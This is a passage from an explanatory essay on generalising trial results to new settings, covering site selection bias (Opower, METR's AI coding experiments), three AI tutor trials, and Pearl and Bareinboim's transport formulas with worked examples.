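In *Scaling Up What Works*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues did this with the organisation in charge of a programme. Kenya wanted to hire extra primary school teachers on short-term contracts. The extra teachers make classes smaller, and the contracts give them a stronger reason to perform well. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, the trial covered 192 government schools in 2010 and 2011. A charity ran the programme in some schools and the government ran it in others. Test scores rose across diverse parts of the country where the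 charity ran the programme, but did not rise where the government ran it.

Schools were randomly assigned to the organisations, so the type of school doesn't explain the difference. Someone who saw only the charity's results would have missed the support factor that mattered most.

Even so, "who ran it" covers many things. Bold and colleagues attribute the government's result to practical constraints and to political forces set off by the expansion itself. Random assignment shows that the organisation in charge mattered, but not which of these explanations is right. A small pilot might have missed the political forces even if the government had run it. Certain contract features did raise learning more under both organisations, but the government did not adopt them outside the trial.

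### When the first sites do best

Opower, an American company, provided an unusually good test of whether results at early sites predict results at later ones. Electricity utilities paid it to send households a two-page letter that compared their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar homes and gave tips for saving energy. Nearly every utility randomly chose some households to get no letter, which made its programme a randomized trial. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analysed 111 of these trials, which covered 8.6 million households.

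In the first ten sites, with more than 500,000 households, the letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.7%. Allcott used these results to forecast the average for the next 101 sites, adjusting for differences such as the share of homes with electric heating. The actual average reduction was 1.26%. The forecasts were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, overstating the effect by a third to a half. For a national programme, the error would have been worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year.

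Sampling error can't explain a miss that large. The early sites differed from the later ones in ways that affected the results. Utilities in richer, more environmentally minded areas tended to join first, and their customers responded more to the letters. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited for evidence from others, and the letters had less effect on their customers. Many utilities also started with the households that used the most electricity and had the most to cut, then expanded to the rest. At a typical utility, each new group of households saved 0.09 percentage points less than the one before.

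Hardly any of the selection between utilities was deliberate, because Opower's founders did not know where the letters would work best. They began with people they knew, called other utilities that might be interested, and approached 50 to 100 to sign up ten. A young AI company looking for pilot customers may do much the same, and the hospitals or firms that say yes are likely to have enthusiastic staff and time to spare.

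Allcott describes this problem in surgery. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation to clear a blocked artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some of their patients might have done better with drugs.

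The bias can also make a tool look less useful than it would be elsewhere. An innovative hospital that volunteers for an AI trial may already have solved the problem the tool addresses, leaving the tool little to add. A buyer therefore has to ask why the early sites volunteered and whether those reasons would make the tool work better or worse there than elsewhere.

Statistical adjustment did not make the Opower forecasts reliable. Forecasts for individual later sites had no correlation with the actual results. Features of the utilities, such as ownership and local incomes, accounted for just under a third of the decline over time. Allcott also tried using such features to improve the estimate as results came in, but found the method unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and few AI tools have randomized results from that many.

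Choosing the trial sites at random from all the sites that might use the programme worked much better, even with a fairly small number. A single buyer can't arrange that, but can ask the vendor for results in the order customers installed the tool, and how many customers declined or dropped out. If the effect has been shrinking, the latest sites are a better guide than the overall average. The 46 Opower programmes that began after January 2012 saved an average of only 1.05%.

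In the Opower data, a randomized result from another site predicted a site's true effect better than a non-randomized comparison at the site itself. But even all 111 trials leave a wide range of plausible effects for the next utility. The site estimates had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points and an average standard error of 0.18, which implies that the standard deviation of true effects across sites (τ) is about 0.41. By rough arithmetic, the confidence interval for the average effect is 1.2% to 1.4%, while the prediction interval for a new site is about 0.5% to 2.1%.

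### Developers who would not work without AI

The Opower sites that joined first were mostly those where the letters worked well. In a trial of AI coding tools, the people who expected to gain most did not take part.

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). That result is now out of date because much better tools have replaced the ones they used. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

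| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from the first study | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

In both experiments, developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. This makes the comparison fair for the tasks they submitted. But by late 2025, more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

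Both kinds of selection make AI look less useful than it was. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, for an average saving of 23%. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks where AI saves the most time, the average saving on the remaining 70 is 11%. METR therefore considers its figures a likely lower bound on the time these developers saved.

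METR judged other problems less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the average time without AI would be too short, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. Developers who did other work while an AI agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken, so their estimates could be too high or too low.

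*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to check whether the withheld tasks were likely to matter. Before each task, developers had estimated how long it would take with and without AI. AI reduced the time taken by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. So developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, as METR's explanation requires.

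The evidence is thin because TFD gives no interval for the difference between 12% and 5%, and it tried several ways of dividing the tasks before choosing one that gave a larger gap. TFD also made a rough allowance for selection. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled those with the largest savings, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high figure, so the 20% shows how much selection could matter and is not a corrected estimate.

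The intervals for the returning developers and the new recruits overlap almost entirely, so the table is only weak evidence that the returning developers gained more, perhaps because they had more practice with AI. We also can't attribute the change from 19% more time to 18% less to better tools alone, because the later figure covers only the original developers who agreed to come back, on the tasks they chose to submit, for a third of the original pay.

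The two cases point in opposite directions because taking part involved different things. A utility that joined Opower's programme got the letters, so places that liked the idea joined early. A developer who joined METR's experiment had to give up AI on half of the tasks, which was the biggest loss for the keenest users. Readers of a volunteer trial can therefore ask what the people who stood to gain most would have had to give up to take part.

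The answer also depends on who will use the tool next. METR's lower bound applies to all the work its own developers do. A company whose programmers rarely use AI may have few people like those who refused, so it shouldn't assume that its gain would be much larger than METR's estimates.

METR is considering several ways to fix the design of its experiment. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from holding any back, though the tasks might be less like their real work. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade more people to go without AI. METR could also assign each developer to use AI on every task or on none, but even more of the keenest AI users would probably refuse to take part, and the experiment would need more people to detect an effect of the same size.

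### Three AI tutors with different results

In three trials published in 2026, students in Sierra Leone learned much more with an AI tutor, students in Tennessee learned slightly more, and students at an American university got lower grades. The trials did not all test the same tutor, so the setting may not be the only reason their results differed.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the Sierra Leone trial, which enrolled 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. For eight weeks, teachers of half the classes used Google's Gemini model in half of their lessons. In those lessons, they introduced the topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, led a discussion and summed up. Maths scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). All the teachers had the same training, so training alone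 doesn't explain the gain. However, no class had the same structured lessons without Gemini, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the lesson plan. Google and Fab AI describe the teachers' contribution as no less essential than Gemini's.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The pupils were behind in maths and already attended daily remedial sessions. Pupils in randomly chosen year groups spent these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with maths exercises and an AI tutor called Khanmigo. Their scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than those of pupils in the other year groups.

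Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, that the tutor is ready for keen pupils but that most pupils don't use it that way. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI, and many pupils in the comparison group used other practice software. So the gain of 0.06 to 0.08 is the effect of the whole programme, and Khanmigo may have contributed very little to it.

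In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the organisation's founder, prefers a larger figure from the same trial, 0.14, which is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. The smaller figures include the many pupils who left the remedial sessions when their scores improved. Oreopoulos and Low note that the method used to get 0.14 overstates the effect on participants if pupils keep some of the benefit after they leave. The smaller figures are a better guide for a school where pupils will come and go as they did in Tennessee.

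Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the University of Maryland's provost asked for a trial before offering an AI assistant to all 40,000 students. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave the assistant to half of 30 instructors, who together taught 2,379 students. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, with weaker evidence (P < 0.10).

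Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and that about 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant harmed only its users, their grades must have fallen by nearly two standard deviations (0.29 / 0.15) to produce the average drop across all courses. That would take an average student into the bottom 3%, which one session with a chatbot is unlikely to do.

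So if the drop is real, most of it must have another cause. Perhaps instructors or students changed their habits once they knew an assistant was available. Recorded participation in online course activities also fell, by 0.90 standard deviations. The drop could also be due to chance, since each side had only about 15 instructors and a few strict markers could move the average. In any case, a buyer can learn little about tutoring from the trial, because the assistant gave students direct answers by default and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer.

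| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo | GPT-4o assistant with course materials |
| Teacher's role | Planned and led each lesson | Supervised remedial sessions | Chose the materials and settings |
| Use of the AI | About 15 hours in eight weeks | Median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
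| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial teaching, often with other software | Similar or identical courses without the assistant |
| Outcome | Independent maths test | School district's maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

Every row of the table differs, as do the country and the students' ages, so the contrast can't show that the setting was responsible. A prediction interval calculated from the three averages would have no clear meaning, because the method needs sites that used the same tool in the same way. The interval would also run roughly 1.5 standard deviations either side of zero, which rules out almost nothing.

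The students' starting points may explain part of the gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. In Sierra Leone, the effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation increase in a student's starting level. By that estimate, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, similar to the gain in Tennessee, where all the pupils were behind. This could be a coincidence, because the two trials used different tests and Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference in effect between stronger and weaker pupils. Reweighting by type of user can adjust for different starting points, but not for the use of different tools (Khanmigo and Gemini) or for whether a teacher led the lesson.

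A fourth trial is a reason not to conclude that AI tutors fail at universities. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) invited instructors, mostly in applied science and maths, to design AI tools for their own classes. They randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51), the same average gain as in Sierra Leone, despite the very different setting.

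Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their students. That is plausible, but every instructor who used AI had designed their own tool, so the trial did not compare these tools with a standard chatbot. The instructors had also agreed to spend time on design, and a university that required this of every lecturer might benefit less. Li and colleagues say that the trial, even with classes from 19 universities, was too small to tell which designs or settings worked better.

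Comparing pupils by how much they used a tutor can also mislead, because pupils choose how much to use it even when researchers choose who has access. Barshay describes a study of another AI tutor, Goblins, that schools in Arizona offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But pupils who practise regularly may be more motivated and might have done better anyway. Teachers also chose which pupils to assign it to. The figure comes from voluntary use within a site, so a school that required every pupil to solve two problems a week could not count on the same gain.

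To find out what the AI itself contributes, researchers have to keep the rest of the programme the same. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district. All of them used the same maths software, but the study randomised whether it included AI help and whether pupils had to show mastery, measured as three correct answers in a row, before moving on. The mastery rule alone did not improve results on a test a week later. Combining it with AI produced the most encouraging results, though these were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material that pupils had practised.

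If that result holds up, the AI needs a rule that makes pupils work through their mistakes. The rule can be built into the software, which makes it a system-given condition. The school still decides whether to set aside practice time and have a teacher in the room.

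## Calculating the expected effect in a new setting

The trials of AI tutors differed in too many ways for anyone to predict one result from another. But when a tool moves to a setting that differs from the original in only one or two known ways, an evaluator can sometimes calculate its effect there before anyone installs it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect *transportable* if it can be calculated from experiments in the original setting, observational data from both settings, and stated assumptions about how the two differ. They complain that most writers list threats to external validity, which looks prudent, while few state the assumptions that would justify using a result elsewhere, because doing so attracts criticism.

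### Drawing where two settings differ

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The earlier example of novices and experts needs three nodes: *X* is whether a user has the tool, *Z* is the user's expertise, and *Y* is whether the user succeeds. Arrows run from *X* to *Y* and from *Z* to *Y*. If users choose whether to get the tool, there is also an arrow from *Z* to *X*, since experts may be keener on it. A randomized trial removes that arrow because it assigns the tool at random.

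The notation do(*x*) means that someone sets *X* to *x*, as in a trial, instead of observing what people choose. So P(*y* | do(*x*)) is the share of users who would succeed if everyone had the tool. P(*y* | *x*) is the share who succeed among those who choose to use it, who may mostly be experts.

Pearl and Bareinboim's *selection diagram* adds nodes labelled *S*. An arrow from *S* to a variable means that whatever determines that variable may differ between the source and the target. If the target may have fewer experts, the diagram is

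*S* → *Z* (expertise) → *Y* (success) ← *X* (tool)

The missing arrows matter most. Leaving out an arrow from *S* to *Y* means assuming that a novice with the tool is as likely to succeed in one office as in the other, and that the same is true of an expert. An evaluator who has already listed the conditions for success can turn the list into a diagram by drawing an arrow from *S* to each condition, unless there is a reason to think that condition is the same in both places.

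An arrow from *S* to *X* means that people in the target are more or less inclined to use the tool than people in the original setting, which doesn't change what the tool does for those who use it. But a manager who offers the tool without requiring anyone to use it needs to know the effect of the offer, which depends on how many people use the tool.

### The transport formula

If *S* points only to *Z*, the formula for the target is

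P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ*z* P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z*)

- P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) is the success rate to expect in the target if everyone there has the tool. The star marks quantities that belong to the target.
- P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) is the success rate with the tool among users of type *z* in the source trial.
- P\*(*z*) is the share of the target's users who are of type *z*.
- Σ*z* means adding up the results for all the types.

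The evaluator averages the trial's results for users with the tool, weighting each type of user by how common it is in the target setting. The evaluator then does the same for users without the tool and subtracts this second average from the first to get the expected effect.

Suppose 90% of the users in the source trial were experts, but only 20% of the target's staff are.

| | Share of source | Share of target | Success without AI | Success with AI | Effect of the tool |
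|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 80% | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Experts | 90% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Whole source | | | 47% | 74.5% | 27.5 points |
| Whole target | | | 26% | 36% | 10 points |

The target's success rate with the tool is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 80% = 36%. Without the tool it is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%. The gain is therefore 10 percentage points, and a manager who relied on the trial's headline figure would expect nearly three times that.

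The forecast is also less precise than the trial's own estimate. If the trial had 1,000 users, half of them with the tool, the 95% confidence interval for the effect in the trial would run from about 22 to 33 points. The interval for the target would run from about −3 to 23 points, because the forecast depends mostly on the trial's 100 novices.

Demographers have weighted results like this for more than a century. Pearl and Bareinboim's contribution was to work out when it gives the right answer. In this example, four things have to be true:

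- Both offices measure expertise in the same way.
- Nothing else that changes the tool's effect differs between them.
- The trial included both novices and experts.
- The tool does not itself change the variable used for weighting.

### Job titles that mean different things

Few employers test their staff's expertise, so an evaluator may use job titles instead. Suppose every senior adviser in the source is an expert and every junior adviser is a novice. The target promotes people sooner, so 60% of its staff are senior, but only a third of those are experts. Weighting by job title gives 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 points. But only 20% of the staff are experts, so the true effect is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points.

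Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar problem with two cities in which people's language skills differ. In their example, language skill doesn't affect the outcome, but it is correlated with age, which does affect it. If people in one city are older, the evaluator has to adjust for age. If the ages are the same and people in one city learn languages sooner, the trial's result applies there unchanged, and adjusting for language skill would introduce an error. When nobody has recorded age, the data look the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to know why the skills differ.

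### A difference that nobody measured

Suppose the tool searches an office's written guidance, and the target's guidance is out of date. Experts there gain only 10 points because they spend time correcting old rules, and novices lose 5 because they believe those rules. The true effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 points, but the formula still gives 10. The evaluator left out an arrow from *S* to *Y* in the diagram.

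The method calculates the consequences of the differences that analysts assume exist between two populations, but it does not detect differences they have missed. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that analysts need enough background knowledge to say where the populations may differ.

Software can do the algebra. *Causal Inference and Data-Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) describes algorithms that take a diagram and a list of the available data and return a correct formula whenever there is one. If an algorithm finds none, no formula exists without stronger assumptions, which is useful to know before paying for a study. But the guarantee applies to the diagram as drawn, so if somebody forgot the arrow for out-of-date guidance, the software would return the wrong formula.

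An evaluator who does think of the guidance may be able to adjust for it. If some users in the trial had current guidance and others had old guidance, *z* can stand for the combination of expertise and guidance, which makes four groups instead of two. If everyone in the trial had the same guidance, the trial has no results for the other kind.

### Users who were missing from the trial

The formula needs a result for every type of user in the target setting, a requirement that statisticians call *overlap*. If the trial included only experts, the success rate with the tool is unknown for novices, who make up 80% of the target's staff.

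Recruiting more experts would not help. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tasks. It gives the example of a two-week experiment that tests a coding agent on routine debugging. After the launch, people start using the agent to migrate code from one system to another. Reweighting the results can adjust for a change in how common debugging is, but it can't be used to estimate the effect on migrations, however much data the experiment collected.

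The evaluator can still give a range. According to the target's own records, novices succeed 20% of the time without the tool. With it, their success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the effect for the whole office is between −10 and 70 points. If the manager assumes that the tool does novices no harm and helps them no more than it helps experts, the range narrows to 6 to 30 points. The second assumption could easily be wrong, as it was for planning articles at IG Group, where novices gained more than experts.

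### Conditions that the tool changes

Expertise is a convenient variable for weighting because people have it before they get the tool. Other conditions change once the tool arrives. Suppose staff at the target currently check 70% of the answers they get from colleagues. In the source trial, users with the tool succeeded 80% of the time when they checked its answer and 30% when they didn't. If staff check the tool's answers as often as they now check their colleagues', the forecast success rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%.

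But the tool's answers are fluent and arrive instantly, so staff might check only 30% of them. The success rate would then be 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%. If the office succeeds 50% of the time without the tool, using it would lower the success rate by 5 points instead of raising it by the forecast 15.

The correct weights are the shares after the tool has arrived:

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ*z* P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z* | do(*x*))

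The office's current records don't contain these shares. If a few people there already use the tool, an evaluator could find out how often they check its answers, but they may not be typical of the office. For example, careful people might avoid the tool, check its answers more when they do use it, and succeed more for other reasons. A hidden factor like carefulness would make the calculation unreliable.

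*Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) shows that separating a process into steps also lets evaluators combine results from different trials. For example, a trial at one hospital might find that a sepsis alert raises the share of patients who get prompt antibiotics from 50% to 60%. A trial at another might find that prompt antibiotics raise survival from 80% to 85%. For a third hospital, the expected effect of the alert on survival is 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 percentage points, a figure neither trial could have produced alone. This estimate holds only if the alert affects survival solely through prompt antibiotics, the third hospital's staff respond to alerts as the first hospital's did, and its patients respond to antibiotics as the second's did.

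### Giving a range when a condition is unmeasured

Sometimes the only unknown is how common a condition is in the target. In the example of novices and experts, the effect in points is 5 + 25 × (share of experts). If the manager thinks that between 10% and 40% of the staff are experts, the effect is between 7.5 and 15 points. If the tool must add at least 12 points to be worth its price, the manager only needs to find out whether at least 28% of the staff are experts, which may be easier than measuring the exact share.

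The problem is harder when a condition was the same for everyone at each source site. The table below adapts a small example from *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) to three imaginary offices.

| | Expert reviewers | Clean records | Effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First office | No | No | 4 points |
| Second office | Yes | Yes | 16 points |
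| New office | Yes | No | Unknown |

Reviewers and clean records together add 12 points to the effect, but the two trials can't show how much each contributes. Without further assumptions, the effect in the new office could be almost anything. If neither condition can change the effect by more than 10 points in either direction, reviewers must contribute between 2 and 10 of the 12 points, so the expected effect in the new office is between 6 and 14 points.

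This calculation assumes that the two contributions are separate and can be added. If reviewers help only where the records are clean, the new office's effect would be 4 points, which is outside the range. Evaluators can include such interactions as extra terms, but they would then have to estimate more unknowns from the same two trials.

The number of independent comparisons between sites is at most one less than the number of sites, no matter how many people took part at each. Boyarsky and colleagues tested their method on seven randomized trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). They withheld one country's result and tried to predict it from the other six trials. Those six gave five comparisons, but the model had nine terms for interest rates, loan sizes, promotion and their combinations.

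For Bosnia, the first assumption limited how much any one term could matter, and the second was that higher interest rates do not make loans more useful. Under these two assumptions, the range of possible effects was still about 4,390 units of household revenue wide. The third assumption, that no interaction or squared term matters more than any of the direct effects, narrowed the range to between 37 and 127. The effect measured in the real trial was 80. For Morocco, where the measured effect was 81, the range under the same three assumptions included both increases and decreases in revenue. Morocco's loans differed from the others in ways that the six trials had hardly covered.

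The method gave no clear answer for Morocco, which is a good sign, because a method that always returned a narrow range would be dangerous. In Bosnia, the third assumption removed 98% of the remaining width, so the narrow range reflects that assumption much more than the six trials. One correct prediction is little evidence that the assumption holds in general. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding assumptions one at a time and reporting the range after each, so that readers can see where the precision comes from.

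These ranges use what the evaluator knows about the new site, so they suit a buyer who can describe that site but has results from only a few others. A prediction interval instead treats the new site as a random draw from sites like the earlier ones.

### Difference or ratio

Even if all the users are of one type, the forecast can depend on whether the evaluator carries over the tool's effect as a difference or a ratio. Suppose experts' success rate in the source setting rose from 50% to 80% with the tool, and the target setting has only experts, who already succeed 70% of the time without it.

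| What stays the same | Calculation | Forecast for the target |
|---|---|---|
| The difference in success | 70% + 30 points | 100% |
| The ratio of success rates | 70% × 1.6 | 112%, which is impossible |
| The ratio of failure rates | 30% × 0.4 = 12% failing | 88% |

The forecast of 88% is correct if the tool prevents 60% of the failures that would occur without it and causes no new ones. Someone who knows how the tool works can judge whether that is plausible.

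*Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Over five years, treatment for high blood pressure cut strokes from 15 to 9 per 1,000 people at mild risk and from 200 to 120 per 1,000 at moderate risk. The ratio was 0.6 in both groups, but the difference was 6 per 1,000 at mild risk and 80 per 1,000 at moderate risk. A doctor who applied the moderate-risk difference to the mild-risk group would predict a negative number of strokes.

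Colnet and colleagues show that the difference is easier to carry over in one respect, because an evaluator has to adjust only for variables that change the effect and can ignore those that merely make success more or less likely for everyone. With yes-or-no outcomes, though, the starting rate often changes the difference itself, as it did with strokes. For such outcomes, they describe a simple model in which the natural choice of measure depends on whether the treatment prevents bad events or causes them. The ratio that stays the same across settings compares the rates of bad events with and without treatment if the treatment prevents them, and the shares of people who escape them if it causes them.

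Choosing a better measure doesn't make up for leaving a group of users out of the trial. Suppose the trial had included only experts, and an evaluator used their results to forecast the success rate for novices, who succeed 20% of the time without the tool. The forecast would be 32% using the ratio of success rates, 50% using the difference, and 68% using the ratio of failure rates. The true figure is 25%. No standard measure gives the right answer, because expertise changes the tool's effect as well as the user's starting success rate.

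### The dispute over diagrams

The choice of measure led to a dispute about whether selection diagrams are useful when effects vary. Huitfeldt and colleagues (2016), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, proposed an approach based on how a treatment moves people from one outcome to another. Huitfeldt (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine*, argues that Pearl and Bareinboim's method carries over the treated group's outcomes without comparing them with the control group's, so it works only if the evaluator has measured every cause of the outcome that differs between the two populations.

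Huitfeldt imagines a trial in men that finds homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. Under Pearl and Bareinboim's method, nobody could apply this result to women without measuring every cause of heart disease that differs between the sexes. Carrying over the size of the effect, which is zero, would be more natural.

If the effect isn't zero, the evaluator has to choose which measure of it to carry over to the new setting. Huitfeldt illustrates this with a fictional trial of Russian roulette in Russia, where 1% of the control group and 18% of the players die within a year. In Norway, 0.5% of people die in a normal year. Applying the ratio of death rates predicts that 9% of Norwegian players would die, while applying the difference predicts 17.5%. The survival ratio predicts 17.1%, and Huitfeldt argues that only this measure has a physical meaning, because it is roughly 5/6, the share of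 empty chambers in the revolver. To use it elsewhere, the evaluator would have to know what affects the game, such as the number of chambers, but not everything that affects mortality in Norway.

Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, reply with a version set in two American cities. In Los Angeles, 1% of the control group and 17.5% of the players die. New York's normal death rate is 5%. A diagram that shows only the game, death and an arrow from *S* to death gives no forecast. They think this is correct, because the diagram gives no reason to expect the cities to be alike in any respect.

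They then add what people know about the game. Death has two independent causes, poor health and bad luck with the revolver, and either is enough to kill. The *S* arrow now points only to health. So 5% of New Yorkers would die anyway, and a sixth of the other 95% would die from the game, for a total of 20.8%. Huitfeldt's survival ratio gives the same answer, but here its stability follows from stated assumptions, and an evaluator can see what would undermine it, such as poor health making people worse at the game or New York's revolvers having five chambers.

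Cinelli and Pearl also drop the assumption that the game never saves anyone who would otherwise have died. The Los Angeles trial still puts New York's figure between 16.8% and 20.8%. A second trial can narrow this range to a single number and test the approach. If 10% of the control group and 25% of the players died in Chicago, the two trials together would imply that the game kills a sixth of those who would have lived and saves nobody. If only 5% of Chicago's control group had died, the equations would give a probability of −1.03 that the game saves someone who would otherwise have died. This is impossible, so the evaluator would know that the cities differ in some further way.

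They apply the method to three real trials of vitamin A for young children. The percentages below come from the numbers of deaths in each trial.

| Trial | Deaths without vitamin A | Deaths with vitamin A | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aceh, Indonesia | 1.06% | 0.78% | 0.29 points | 0.73 |
| West Java, Indonesia | 4.59% | 3.22% | 1.37 points | 0.70 |
| Sarlahi, Nepal | 1.48% | 1.05% | 0.44 points | 0.71 |

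Cinelli and Pearl used the Aceh trial and West Java's normal death rate to predict that 3.3% of the treated children in West Java would die, close to the actual 3.2%. Assuming the same difference in death rates as in Aceh would have given 4.3%. If vitamin A never kills anyone, their model assumes that the ratio of treated to untreated children's death rates is the same everywhere, and it was almost the same in all three places. They warn that the model could fail where children mostly die of causes that vitamin A doesn't affect, because the ratio would be closer to 1 there even if the vitamin worked just as well against measles and diarrhoea.

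The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both base their forecast on knowledge of how the treatment works and would refuse to make one without it. Cinelli and Pearl's refined diagram is the better tool for finding when a constant ratio will fail. But its arrows don't show that either cause of death is enough by itself, which is stated in an equation next to the diagram. Nilsson, Bonander and colleagues (2021), in *A directed acyclic graph for interactions*, point out that standard causal diagrams can't show whether interactions are present on a given scale, and propose a new kind that can. So Huitfeldt has a point about diagrams without equations. An evaluator who draws only arrows will often conclude that no forecast is possible, when a little knowledge of the tool would support one.

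The check with two trials could be useful for AI tools, which both rescue failing cases and spoil good ones. If the tool rescues the same share *r* and spoils the same share *s* everywhere, then

success with the tool = (1 − *s*) × success without it + *r* × failure without it

Two groups with different starting rates are enough to solve for *r* and *s*. For the novices and experts in the running example, *r* comes out at about −0.12, which is impossible. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the two groups differ only in their success rates without the tool.

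### Populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts

The formula deals mainly with a change of users, one of four kinds of difference that the political scientists Egami and Hartman distinguish.

| Kind of validity | What may differ in the target | Example for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The people or cases | Fewer of the users are experts |
| Treatment | The version of the intervention | The vendor has replaced the model |
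| Outcome | What the evaluator measures | The trial counted approved drafts, but the buyer wants clients' problems solved |
| Context | Conditions that did not vary within the study | The office's guidance is out of date |

The same condition can be a population difference in one study and a context difference in another. For example, out-of-date guidance is a population difference if some teams in the trial had it, and the evaluator can then reweight the results. If none did, it is a context difference, and the evaluator needs data from other sites or an assumption about how guidance affects the tool.

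Changes in the treatment or outcome are hard to correct for after a trial has ended, so it is better to test the version the buyer will get and measure the outcome the buyer wants. Egami and Hartman also suggest the less ambitious goal of predicting only whether the effect will be positive or negative. This requires weaker assumptions and may be enough for a manager deciding whether a cheap tool is safe to try, but it isn't enough to justify an expensive one.

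*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to ratings of AI systems. For example, a developer might pay online workers to rate a chatbot's answers. The workers may be younger and better educated than the chatbot's eventual users, they may see different answers, and some may skip sensitive material. The paper's method corrects for these problems in two ways. It predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, partly from the ratings of a language model that plays such a person. It also gives more weight to workers and answers that resemble those in the new setting. The estimate is sound if either correction is good enough.

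In tests on simulated and partly simulated data, the method's intervals contained the true average more reliably than those of existing methods. But the method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same answer the same way in both places, which is what the missing arrow from *S* to *Y* represents. If a developer records age and education but not whether someone is ill, the method will use healthy workers' ratings to estimate those of patients of the same age and education, who may find the same answer much less helpful. Another limitation is that the method estimates an average rating, not the effect of the tool.

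The target can also change after the evaluator describes it. Chou and colleagues point out that some users get better at prompting a model, while others have a bad early experience and don't come back even after the model improves. If training and experience raised the share of experts in the example office from 20% to 40%, the expected effect would rise from 10 points to 15. If the experts instead gave up on the tool and only novices kept using it, the effect across the whole office would fall to 4 points.

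## What failed clinical rollouts show, and what they cannot show

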